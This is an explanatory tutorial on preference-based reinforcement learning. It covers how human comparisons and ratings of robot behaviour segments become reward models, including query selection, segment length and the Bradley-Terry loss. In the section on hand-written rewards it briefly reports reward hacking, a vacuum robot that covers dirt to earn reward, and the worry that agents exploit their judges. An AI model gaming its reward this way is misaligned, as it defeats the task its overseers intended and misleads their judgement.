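# Turning human judgements of behaviour segments into rewards for reinforcement learning

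## What segments, labels and reward signals are

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number, the reward, after each action, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. For many tasks, especially in robotics, nobody can write a formula that gives the right rewards, but almost anyone can watch a few seconds of a robot's behaviour and tell whether it is going well. Preference-based reinforcement learning, and the wider field of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turn such judgements into a reward signal that a computer can calculate at every step without a person watching.

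### A walking robot as a decision process

A simulated four-legged robot has to head north across a field while avoiding the holes in it. Its state, s, is everything that affects what happens next: its position, its joint angles and how fast each part moves. Its action, a, is the set of torques its motors apply over the next fraction of a second. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and training consists of changing the policy.

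The standard frame for such a problem is the Markov decision process. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, define it by five parts: the states, the actions, a transition function p(s′|s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent aims to maximise its expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

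Suppose a designer gives the robot 1 point per metre north, takes away 10 for falling into a hole, and sets γ to 0.9. The robot stands just south of a hole. If it walks straight on, it gets 1 on the first step and −10 on the second, which ends the run with a return of 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8. If it sidesteps, it gets 0, then 1, then 1, for a return of 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Walking straight on gives the higher first reward, but sidestepping gives the higher return.

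The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Here it is −8 for going straight on and 1.71 for the sidestep. The state value V(s) is the expected return when the policy chooses the action as well. If the robot currently picks each option half the time, V(s) is about −3.1. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The sidestep has an advantage of about +4.9.

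### Why judging is easier than writing a reward or demonstrating

The designer chose the 1 and the −10 arbitrarily, without knowing whether a hole should offset ten metres of progress or a hundred. If the penalty is too small, the robot may cut across holes to save time, and if it is too large, the robot may learn to stand still to avoid falling. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists this kind of unknown trade-off among four reasons why hand-written rewards go wrong. Another is that some events, such as a patient's death in a treatment-planning problem, call for an infinite penalty. The usual algorithms can't handle infinite values, so the designer has to pick a finite one.

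Their other two reasons are the difficulty of reward shaping and the risk of reward hacking. Designers often add small rewards along the way to guide learning, which is called reward shaping, but it is hard to keep the agent from pursuing these instead of the goal. Reward hacking is when the agent collects the reward without doing the task. Wirth and colleagues give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, so it can earn the reward by covering the dirt up.

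A person could instead demonstrate the task, and the agent would either copy the actions or infer a reward from them. But few people could steer all the joints of a four-legged robot by hand. Even when people can demonstrate a task, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the agent struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Judging takes less skill, because the person only has to recognise good walking on the screen. Zhang and colleagues compare the judge to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it. Judges can still make mistakes, and Kaufmann and colleagues mention the worry that an agent may learn to exploit them.

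### From segments to signals

A segment is a short run of consecutive state-action pairs, (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁) and so on, cut from the agent's behaviour up to some fixed length. The person sees it as a video clip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used clips one to two seconds long. A label is the person's recorded judgement, and it takes one of two main forms.

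A comparison covers two segments. The person picks the better one or calls them equal, and the database stores (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5). If the person cannot compare them, researchers usually discard the pair. A rating covers one segment. *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses three grades: 0 for bad, such as entering a hazardous area, 1 for neutral, and 2 for good, such as moving towards a goal. It then gives every state in the segment the same grade, which is a simplification. If the walking robot walked north well for a second and then fell, the whole clip would get a 0, including the good steps before the fall. Deciding which steps were responsible for a label is called credit assignment, and comparisons raise the same problem.

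Labels cover only a small fraction of the agent's steps, so an algorithm has to generalise from them to the rest. The most common method is to train a reward model, a function r̂(s, a) that is usually a neural network, until its scores for segments agree with the labels. The model can then score any step, including the millions that nobody watched, and the agent trains on those scores as if they were an ordinary reward.

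A guidance signal is also a number computed for each state from labels, but it scales or adds to another reward instead of defining the whole task. Luan and colleagues use one in skill discovery, which means training a single policy to perform many distinct behaviours without a task reward. Their base reward is higher the farther the agent travels, in a learned set of coordinates, in the direction the current skill prescribes. They multiply this reward by a signal w(s) between 0 and 2, which is higher near states from good segments and lower near states from bad ones. In the running example, the robot would still learn to walk in several ways, but it would get little reward for travelling near the holes.

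### The labelling loop, online and offline

Most systems run the same cycle. The agent acts for a while and stores what it did. The algorithm picks some of the stored segments for a person to label, then fits the reward model or guidance signal to all the labels so far. The agent trains on the updated signal, and the cycle repeats with its new behaviour. The agent can keep training while the labels come in. Luan and colleagues, for instance, ask for a fixed batch of labels at regular intervals until the budget runs out.

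Collecting labels repeatedly during training matters because early behaviour is uninformative. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *B-Pref* that an agent with a random policy visits few kinds of state and does nothing coherent, so a teacher can convey little by choosing between its clips. For example, a person comparing clips of a robot twitching on its back cannot express a preference about how it should deal with holes. That becomes possible only once the robot can walk.

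This is online learning, in which the agent acts during training and new labels arrive as its behaviour changes. In offline learning, the algorithm receives a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour and the agent gathers no more experience. Wirth and colleagues describe the offline (or batch) case as a single pass through the cycle. It suits robots that are expensive to run or dangerous to operate when only partly trained. The drawback is that nobody can correct the reward signal when it is wrong in situations outside the recordings. For example, if no robot in the dataset came near a hole, people cannot express their view of holes by labelling that data.

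### Scripted teachers and test beds

Most published results rely largely on labels from a scripted teacher, a program that stands in for the person and labels segments using a hidden true reward or rule. The simplest version adds up the hidden reward over each of two segments and labels the one with the higher total as preferred. For the walking robot, it would count metres north, subtract for falls, and return a label immediately. The learning algorithm receives only the labels, not the hidden reward.

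Lee and colleagues give two reasons for using a script instead of real people. Tests with people are too slow for comparing many algorithms, and they provide no true reward to measure success against, whereas a script does. The researchers divide the average return of the agent that learned from labels by the return of an agent trained directly on this hidden reward, so a score near 1 means that the agent lost little by learning from labels.

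A teacher that never errs is a poor likeness of a person, so *B-Pref* also includes five flawed ones, each with a single fault. One answers at random, with odds that depend on the segments' returns R₁ and R₂:

P(segment 1 preferred) = exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons. The constant β sets how reliable the teacher is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches the perfect teacher. At β = 1, the value in *B-Pref*, it prefers a segment whose return is one point higher about 73 per cent of the time. Another teacher gives the wrong answer in a tenth of cases. A third skips pairs in which neither segment earns enough reward, and a fourth declares near-ties equal. The last is short-sighted and multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the segment. In a segment of 50 steps,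 a fall at the start carries less than 1 per cent of the weight of a fall at the end.

*Preference Transformer* (2023) directly checks how often real people and scripts agree, and reports further differences between them. A good score with a scripted teacher is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

The tasks come from a few shared test beds. MuJoCo is a physics simulator for jointed bodies in contact with the ground or objects, and researchers use it mostly for locomotion tasks like the walking robot's. Meta-World is a collection of manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pressing a button or sweeping an object into a hole. D4RL is a set of recorded datasets for offline learning, with locomotion, maze and manipulation tasks.

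### The work before 2017

The early systems differ mainly in how much behaviour the person judges at once. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) has the person judge single steps. In TAMER, their framework, a trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program fits a model of the trainer's responses and always takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It does not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered a move's long-term effects.

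Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. The best automatic methods of the time eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games to do so and learned nothing in the first hundred. In the second task, Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. This task exposed the weakness of step-by-step judgement, because the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to respond to a particular action. Knox and Stone had to spread each key press over the steps between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before it.

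Two years later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *Preference-Based Policy Learning* had the expert rank whole runs instead. The robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, and a ranking algorithm fits an estimate of how good any policy is. The robot then searches for a policy that scores well on the estimate and differs from those already shown. In a simulated maze, with runs of 2,000 steps, the robot reached the far end after 39 demonstrations on average. A version that used the expert's preferences directly, with no fitted estimate, needed 140, which is an early argument for learning a model of the judge. The "expert" was in fact a rule that preferred whichever run got closer to the goal or arrived sooner, so the experiment is little evidence of how patient a human judge would be. Akrour and colleagues also suspected that an expert may like or dislike only a fragment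 of a run.

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) describes a method in which an expert compares two short runs that begin in the same state and picks the one more like the desired behaviour. Each run lasted ten steps in Mountain Car and 300 in a bicycle-balancing task, or a few seconds of riding. The method keeps a probability distribution over what the expert's ideal policy might be and updates it after each answer. It can also choose its queries. In Mountain Car, 50 chosen queries did as well as more than 500 random ones, but in two of the four test tasks choosing hardly helped. Here too a program played the expert. The common starting state makes the two runs easy to compare, but it requires a simulator that can place the agent in any chosen state. Christiano and colleagues later dropped that requirement when they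 combined comparisons of short clips with deep neural networks.

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) used numerical ratings of whole attempts instead of comparisons between them. Choosing between two runs conveys at most one bit of information, whereas they cited psychological experiments in which people conveyed between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when judging a stimulus along one dimension. They treated the ratings as noisy, and their algorithm requested one only when its uncertainty about an attempt was large relative to the estimated noise. They tested it on a real robot hand that had to pick up a box filled with metal, with a human giving the ratings. In each of three trials of 150 grasps, the robot learned a good grasp, after 6, 12 and 27 ratings respectively, though a thumb joint failed during the third trial. A simple hand-written reward based on finger force also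 got the box off the table, but the robot did not keep it upright. The experiment was small, but it is one of the few from this period with a physical robot and a human judge.

Preference training of language models descends from this line of work, though the person usually judges a whole response to a prompt instead of a segment. Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to the preference-based work of 2011.

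## Deciding what to ask people and about which segments

Anyone who sets up the labelling loop has to choose what kind of answer to ask for, how long the clips should be, and which of the thousands of stored segments to show. The amount of time people can spend labelling limits all three choices. In *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024), twenty online workers each answered 20 comparison queries in sessions of about 25 minutes, which included a tutorial and a questionnaire. The resulting 400 answers took roughly eight paid hours, and several methods in this section use more than 400 answers to learn a single simulated task.

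### Comparisons, ranked lists and ratings

Comparisons are the default because they need no scale. A person who watches two clips of the walking robot can see that the second one limps less without deciding how bad limping is. But the person has to watch both clips to give at most one bit of information, or about 1.6 bits if "equal" is also allowed. The label also doesn't show how large the difference is, so preferring a smooth stride to a fall produces the same label as preferring it to a slight stumble.

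Ranking more than two segments gives more information about preferences from the same clips. Listwise Reward Estimation (LiRE) builds a ranked list from ordinary comparisons by inserting one segment at a time. The person compares the new segment with the one in the middle of the list, then with the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until the segment has a place. Ten segments need at most 25 comparisons, and the finished list gives the order of all 45 pairs. The order of the other 20 or more pairs is inferred, so it is reliable only if the person's answers are right. A mistake early in an insertion puts the segment in the wrong half of the list, which makes several of the inferred pairs wrong too.

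White and colleagues' rating-based reinforcement learning and COLLIE both use ratings, which need half as much viewing per label as comparisons. A rating on a ten-point scale can carry up to 3.3 bits, but only if people use all ten points equally often. Early in training, nearly every clip of the walking robot is bad. If people rate 95 clips in 100 "bad" and the other five "good", each label carries about 0.3 bits on average, whereas someone comparing two bad clips can still say which is less bad. People also have to keep their standards consistent. They may rate a clip "good" when the robot can barely stand, but would rate the same clip "bad" once it can run, and the database then contains labels based on both standards.

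In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that comparisons work best. They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments: six MuJoCo locomotion tasks, one Meta-World task and three driving tasks. The feedback consisted of comparisons between segments, ratings from 1 to 10, demonstrations, corrections (an improved version of a segment), descriptions (a score for a cluster of similar states and actions) and comparisons between two such clusters. They trained each reward model on 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps or on 10,000 clusters.

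The two cluster-based feedback types generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Across the environments, other types matched or beat ordinary comparisons. In three environments, some types produced agents that matched experts trained on the true reward. When Metz and colleagues added noise, reward models trained on ratings or comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those trained on descriptions. An average of all six reward models matched the best single type in one running task but did no better than the typical single type in a walking task.

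This is decent evidence that comparisons have no special advantage as data, but weak evidence about which format suits people. Every feedback type got 10,000 labels, regardless of how long a person would need to produce one. At the pace of Holk and colleagues' workers, 10,000 comparisons would take about 200 hours. The simulated ratings came from sorting true returns into ten equal bands, so the rater's standard stayed constant apart from the noise the researchers added. Metz and colleagues also concede that collecting descriptions from real people is difficult.

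### Adding a reason to the comparison

Suppose a person prefers a clip in which the robot moves slowly and stays away from bystanders. The preference could reflect the robot's speed or its distance from people, and an algorithm may need many more comparisons to tell which. Holk and colleagues let the person add a written reason. A language model, GPT-4, checks the reason against a fixed list of features, which for their robot were distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed. It identifies which features the person mentioned, whether the person approved, and whether the value was high or low. A program then finds the stretch of the preferred clip where each mentioned feature was highest or lowest, and training raises or lowers the predicted reward for that stretch.

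In two simulated tasks, an agent learned faster from 200 comparisons with reasons than from 400 without. But a script generated the reasons, which were about forward speed in the running task and distance to the target in the reaching task. Those quantities make up most of the true reward in each task, so few human explanations would be as useful.

The user study is better evidence. Two groups of twenty workers judged clips of a robot moving among people. The agent that learned from comparisons with reasons reached a reward of just above 0.8, against about 0.6 for comparisons alone. Workers answered "none" to 14 per cent of the queries. In the group that could give reasons, workers who had a preference explained it 61 per cent of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a human reader on which feature the worker meant in 86 per cent of cases and on whether the worker approved of it in 77 per cent. In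 11.5 per cent of cases, it picked out a feature the worker had not mentioned. Both groups answered the same number of queries, so the result does not account for the time people spent writing reasons.

Labellers can explain a preference more quickly by ticking a box than by writing out their reasons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot's behaviour, each with tags such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path" to give the reason. Their reward model is trained to predict the tags as well as the preference. They also tried penalising large or abruptly changing rewards, which requires nothing from the labeller. Three people then chose between the resulting agents' paths without knowing which agent had produced each one.

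| Training of the reward model | Runs that reached the goal safely | Share of blind choices won |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 65.0% | 23% |
| Comparisons and tags | 68.3% | 67% |
| Comparisons and penalty | 81.7% | 82% |
| Comparisons, tags and penalty | 73.3% | 80% |

These figures are for the higher of two weights on the learned reward. At the lower weight, the full combination had the best success rate, 78.3 per cent against 75.0 for the penalty without tags, and the blind scores were again about equal. Tags clearly helped a reward model that had no penalty. With the penalty, they added some clearance from obstacles and little else, so a designer should try the penalty, which needs no extra human input, before asking people for tags.

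In *Tell me why*, Karalus (2024) asks the person to mark which steps of the two segments decided their answer. Marking steps requires no knowledge of the robot's sensors or any feature list. Karalus then trains the model to be most sensitive to its inputs at the marked steps. Karalus reports faster learning with 700 comparisons per task, but the teacher was simulated, so the result doesn't show whether people mark steps reliably.

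### Letting people name what they are comparing

People sometimes can't easily say which run is better overall, because each is better in a different way. For example, a robot has to move toast from a tray to a plate. In one run it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, ask people which run is better on each of several axes, such as hygiene, speed or quality of plating. In the toast task, people typed in their own axes. They gave 1,477 answers about 295 pairs of runs, using 41 axis names.

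A single reward model takes the name of an axis as text and scores the run on that axis. The policy then learns from recorded runs with their scores written into its instructions, and at test time the operator writes in the scores they want. On four tasks with a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per task, this policy succeeded 75 per cent of the time on average. The next best method, which imitated demonstrations and successful attempts, succeeded 37 per cent of the time. A policy trained on overall comparisons of the same pairs succeeded 33 per cent of the time. Using roughly as many overall comparisons as axis answers raised this only to 34 per cent, though one task had fewer comparisons because matching the number was impractical.

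The last result is the most important because it suggests that more answers to an ambiguous question don't help much. The headline gap is somewhat inflated, though, because one task was to put a cube into whichever of three bowls the operator wanted. A policy with only an overall score had no way of receiving that choice, and its success rates of 19 and 43 per cent are around what guessing would give. Without this task, the averages are 73 per cent for axis comparisons and 40 per cent for imitation. The researchers also fixed the axes in advance in three of the four tasks, so most of the robot evidence concerns the use of separate axes, and only the toast task tests letting people name them.

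The policy must also be able to use the extra detail. Torne and colleagues tested this in a simulated task of putting two objects away in the right order. A policy trained with the axis scores kept separate succeeded 84 per cent of the time, and one trained on overall comparisons succeeded 79 per cent of the time. When they averaged the axis scores into one number and trained a policy by a different method, it succeeded 18 per cent of the time.

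People watched each pair once and answered several questions about it, so each answer about an axis took less time to collect than an overall comparison. Torne and colleagues put the speed-up at about 1.85 times per label. With five axes, a pair still takes about 2.7 times as long as it would with one overall question, so the same working hours cover far fewer pairs.

The feedback format can vary from query to query. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a robot learning to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase, chooses among formats such as approval, correction and ranking. Each format's score rises with the probability that the person will answer in it, falls with the effort it takes, and includes a bonus if the robot has rarely tried it. The queries are about single states and actions, but the same scoring method would work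 for segments.

### How long a segment should be

A short clip usually contains one event, so people can judge it quickly, but it can end before the event has consequences. A one-second clip might show the walking robot moving quickly towards a hole, and a reasonable person would call that good. A twenty-second clip would also show the robot falling in, but its label would have to sum up both nineteen seconds of competent walking and the fall.

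Researchers have chosen very different segment lengths. Christiano and colleagues used one to two seconds, and many later locomotion studies use 50 steps, which is about 1.5 seconds in some simulators. Torne and colleagues show whole runs, because two short segments may come from different stages of a task, and people struggle to say whether placing a plate well is better than reaching for a cup well. Nayak and colleagues avoid this problem by giving both clips the same start, goal and obstacles, which is easy in a simulator but laborious with a real robot.

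Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, worked out mathematically how much an agent gains from shorter segments. They divide each episode of H steps into m equal segments and consider two kinds of label. With binary feedback, the person gives a thumbs up with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)), where x is the sum of rewards in the segment, and otherwise a thumbs down. With sum feedback, the person reports x plus noise. Du and colleagues measure the outcome by cumulative regret, the total return the agent loses over all its episodes compared with the best policy.

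For binary feedback their bound on the regret contains the factor

exp(H·r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest reward possible in one step. In their experiments H was 100 and r_max was 0.5. With one label per episode the factor is e²⁵, or about 70 billion, and with 20 labels per episode it is about 3.5. They also prove that no algorithm can escape an exponential penalty of nearly this size. The measured regret in a small test problem with nine states rose explosively as they cut the number of segments from 20 to 1.

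The cause is the shape of the curve, which is nearly flat at high sums. Say that a good walking policy earns 0.5 on each of 100 steps and a slightly worse one earns 0.45. Over a whole episode the sums are 50 and 45, and the person gives both a thumbs up with near certainty, so the labels don't show which policy is better. Over five steps the sums are 2.5 and 2.25, and the chances of a thumbs up are 92.4 and 90.5 per cent, a difference that enough labels will reveal.

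For sum feedback, the number of segments, m, barely affects the best achievable regret, which grows with the square root of H times the number of episodes and depends on m only through a logarithm. Splitting an episode into more segments gives more observations, but each observation covers fewer steps, and the two effects cancel out when estimating the return of the whole episode.

These results count regret per episode, and an episode with 20 segments needs 20 labels. Under sum feedback, cutting up the episode therefore multiplies the labelling work for almost no gain. Under binary feedback, cutting helps until the answers are a good mix of thumbs up and thumbs down, after which it mostly adds labels. So if people are giving nearly all clips a thumbs up, or nearly all a thumbs down, the clips may be too long.

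The theory assumes that people add up rewards correctly over any length, so it leaves out the main drawback of short clips, which is that they hide consequences. It also doesn't cover comparisons, although the Bradley-Terry model uses the same curve, which flattens when one segment is far better than the other. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026), finds the same contrast between binary and sum feedback with linear function approximation, which uses a weighted combination of known features instead of a separate entry for every state and action. It also considers segments of unequal length under binary feedback. The regret bound is lowest when lengths are equal, but it isn't known whether this is a property of the problem or a by-product of the proof. Segment length also affects policy updates, a topic that belongs under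 credit assignment.

### Which segments to show

The simplest rule is uniform sampling, which picks stored segments at random. Holk and colleagues used it, and it is harder to beat than it looks. In Wilson and colleagues' early experiments, more sophisticated selection hardly helped in two of four tasks. However, uniform sampling wastes questions on repetitive or irrelevant segments, which make up much of what an agent stores.

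The most common alternative is to choose pairs by disagreement. The designer trains several reward models, often three, on the same labels from different random starting points, and shows people the pairs on which the models' predicted preferences vary most. A label is expected to be most informative where the models' predictions are uncertain.

Another rule favours segments whose states lie far from their nearest neighbours, so that the labels cover the whole range of behaviour. But it doesn't distinguish useful novelty from useless novelty. For example, it may keep selecting segments of a robot thrashing on its back, because the thrashing constantly produces new poses.

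QPA, a method by Hu and colleagues, draws queries from the agent's most recent behaviour. A reward model has to be accurate on the states that the current policy visits, and labels for behaviour the agent has abandoned contribute little to that. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested QPA alongside other methods on six Meta-World tasks. It reached 90 per cent success at locking a door but only 26 per cent at closing a window. It averaged 53 per cent, the same as PEBBLE, the standard algorithm that most of these methods extend. Ni and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own, so QPA may do better in tests run by its designers.

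### Why pairs that look alike give poor labels

Recent segments from a single policy tend to resemble one another, and choosing pairs by disagreement also tends, less obviously, to select similar ones. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, studied this problem both mathematically and with human labels. They labelled pairs of 1.5-second clips themselves, 60 pairs for each size of difference in true return, and checked their answers against the true reward. The smaller the difference, the more often they were wrong. They knew the tasks well and had written instructions about what to prioritise, so they were probably better labellers than most.

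They then proved that disagreement favours exactly these pairs if each reward model estimates a segment's return with a random error of the same typical size for every segment. For example, three models' estimates of the difference between two returns might be off by −1, 0 and +1. If the two segments are equally good, the models disagree strongly, putting the probability that the first is better at 27, 50 and 73 per cent. If the first segment is better by 5 points, the same errors give 98.2, 99.3 and 99.8 per cent. The Bradley-Terry curve is steep near a tie and flat away from it, so only the near-tie looks uncertain.

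The proof relies heavily on the assumption of equal errors. Real ensembles also disagree about unfamiliar segments, and labelling a pair that contains one can be valuable even if the pair isn't close. The proof shows only that selection favours pairs of similar-looking segments when everything else is equal.

Near-ties are less obviously bad questions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, answers to near-ties are unreliable, but their probability also changes fastest with the true difference, so many such answers would give a good estimate of it. The case against near-ties is strongest if people can't see differences below some threshold and guess, because then no number of answers helps. Mu and colleagues' human test can't distinguish between the two explanations, since accuracy falls towards one half under both. Even so, an agent gains little from knowing which of two almost equal strides is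 better, and when labels are few, a reward model can easily fit the wrong ones.

Their remedy starts before any labelling, with 500,000 to a million steps of skill discovery. A small network then learns to predict the return of each skill under the current reward model. Each candidate pair of segments, produced by skills z₀ and z₁, gets the score

(1 + |R(z₀) − R(z₁)|) × (1 + disagreement)

with both quantities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A pair with maximum disagreement but no difference in return scores 1 × 2 = 2. A pair with a difference of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.5 scores 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7, so the person sees that one.

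To test this, Mu and colleagues wrote a scripted teacher that answers at random when the two segments' returns are too close. At the strictest setting, this teacher could tell apart 33 per cent of the pairs chosen by disagreement in the cheetah running task, and 48 per cent of those chosen by the new score. The share rose from 24 to 46 per cent in the two-legged running task, but only from 36 to 38 per cent for the four-legged robot walking and from 25 to 29 per cent for it running. Human labellers also found S-EPOA's pairs easier to tell apart than those of three other methods.

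S-EPOA learned faster than the methods it was compared with in most tasks, but only partly because it asked better questions. Skill discovery improved results considerably even with ordinary disagreement sampling. The scripted teacher also gave S-EPOA an advantage, because it answered at random when the full trajectories containing the two segments had similar returns, and S-EPOA's selection score is higher for pairs whose trajectories differ in return. S-EPOA had a higher average return than SURF, a strong competing method, at every budget from 500 to 10,000 labels, but at each budget the spread across training runs of at least one method was larger than the difference between the averages.

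SENIOR directly selects pairs of segments that look different. Ni and colleagues sample pairs at random and keep the 30 per cent with the most movement, measured by how thinly the positions of the robot's hand are spread through space. From these they choose the pairs whose two segments differ most in their main direction of movement. This filters out clips of an arm hovering in one place and pairs that show the same reach twice. The calculation finds the line along which the hand moved but not which way it went, so it may treat opening a door and closing it as the same movement.

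Ni and colleagues combine this selection with a bonus that steers the agent towards rarely visited states that resemble preferred segments. With 250 labels in four of the Meta-World tasks and 1,000 in the other two, the best version averaged 97 per cent success, against 70 per cent for the best competing method. In the door-locking task it came close to 100 per cent with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. They also moved policies trained in simulation to a real arm and ran 20 trials per task. SENIOR's policy opened a door in 85 per cent of trials and a box in 90 per cent, while the best competing method succeeded in 55 per cent on each task.

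The labels came from an error-free scripted teacher, which judges look-alikes as easily as any other pair, so these results don't show that SENIOR's pairs are easier for people. The benefit must have come from something else, perhaps from showing more clips in which the arm does something relevant to the task. Removing either the selection rule or the exploration bonus lowered performance, so the 97 per cent is due to both together. CLARIFY handles look-alikes differently, by learning a latent space in which clearly different segments lie far apart.

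### A budget of 100 labels

Suppose a designer can collect only 100 answers about the walking robot and uses two-second clips. The table shows what different question formats yield if every answer is right and, for the ratings, if people use all three grades equally often.

| Use of 100 answers | Clips played | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of separate pairs | 200 | 100 ordered pairs |
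| Four ranked lists of ten | 200, with 40 different clips | 180 ordered pairs |
| Ratings with three grades | 100 | about 3,300 ordered pairs, none within a grade |
| Comparisons on five axes | 40 | 20 pairs, each judged in five ways |

The ratings yield far more pairs, but all 3,300 come from the same 100 judgements and together contain at most 158 bits of information. If the rater's standard shifts halfway through, hundreds of those pairs are wrong. By Torne and colleagues' timing, 100 axis comparisons take only as long as 54 overall comparisons, but they cover just 40 clips, which is very few for a robot that has to learn about holes, slopes and walls.

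How pairs are chosen affects how useful the comparisons are. With Mu and colleagues' noisy teacher and the cheetah figures, choosing 100 pairs by disagreement would give 33 real judgements and 67 guesses, about 33 of them wrong. Choosing them by Mu and colleagues' skill-based score would give 48 real judgements and 52 guesses, about 26 of them wrong. A "can't tell" button would remove most of the wrong labels in both cases, but the unused answers would still have to be paid for.

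Clip length also affects how long rating takes. Watching 100 two-second clips takes just over three minutes, while watching 100 whole runs of twenty seconds takes more than half an hour. If raters can only give a thumbs up or down, their answers for the whole runs might be nearly identical.

One reasonable split, which no experiment here has tested, would begin with 20 comparisons of widely spread clips, because almost every rating at that stage would be "bad". Once the robot can walk, 60 ratings of recent clips could teach it about holes, with each clip long enough to show whether the robot falls in. For the last 20 answers, people could judge ten pairs of good clips with visibly different movement, comparing each pair once for speed and once for distance from the holes.

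## Fitting a reward function to comparisons

Once people have compared some pairs of clips, an algorithm has to find a reward function that agrees with their answers. The standard method looks for the reward that makes those answers most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. The unreliable teacher in *B-Pref* uses the same model in reverse, to produce answers from a hidden reward. Robot-arm researchers still use the standard method. For example, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) tests it against a version for ranked lists.

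### From a probability to a loss

Let R̂₁ and R̂₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards r̂(s, a) over two segments of equal length. With β set to 1, dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley-Terry formula by exp(R̂₁) gives the probability that a person prefers segment 1:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R̂₁ − R̂₂)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two returns. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. The returns have no discount, so the model assumes people don't care when something happens in the clip.

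Training also needs a number that falls as the predictions improve. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

L = −μ log P − (1 − μ) log(1 − P)

where μ is 1 if the person preferred segment 1, 0 if they preferred segment 2, and 0.5 if they called the two equal. Adding this up over the database and minimising it gives the reward model under which the recorded answers are most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

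The gradient is simple. When the gap R̂₁ − R̂₂ grows, log P changes at the rate 1 − P and log(1 − P) at the rate −P, so the loss changes at the rate

−μ(1 − P) + (1 − μ)P = P − μ

Each step's reward enters its segment's sum once. The loss therefore has slope P − μ with respect to every step reward in segment 1, and μ − P with respect to every step reward in segment 2. For a neural network with weights θ, the chain rule gives

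∇L = (P − μ) × (sum of ∇r̂ over segment 1 − sum of ∇r̂ over segment 2)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ.

### One gradient step by hand

For example, the model might predict rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for the first of two three-step segments and 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 for the second. The returns are then 1.2 and 0.2, so P is 0.731. To keep the arithmetic easy, we treat the six rewards as separate numbers that training can adjust, with a learning rate of 0.1.

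If the person preferred segment 1, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 and the slope is 0.731 − 1 = −0.269. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so each reward in segment 1 rises by 0.027 and each reward in segment 2 falls by 0.027. If the person preferred segment 2 instead, the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.313 and the slope is 0.731. Each reward in segment 1 then falls by 0.073, and each reward in segment 2 rises by the same amount.

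| | Before | After "segment 1 is better" | After "segment 2 is better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of segment 1 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.98 |
| Return of segment 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| P | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Loss for that answer | 0.31 or 1.31 | 0.27 | 1.01 |

The reversed answer moves the rewards 2.7 times as far because the model had given it a lower probability. With a gap of 5 between the returns, the ratio would be about 150. A single wrong answer on an obvious pair can therefore undo the effect of many correct answers.

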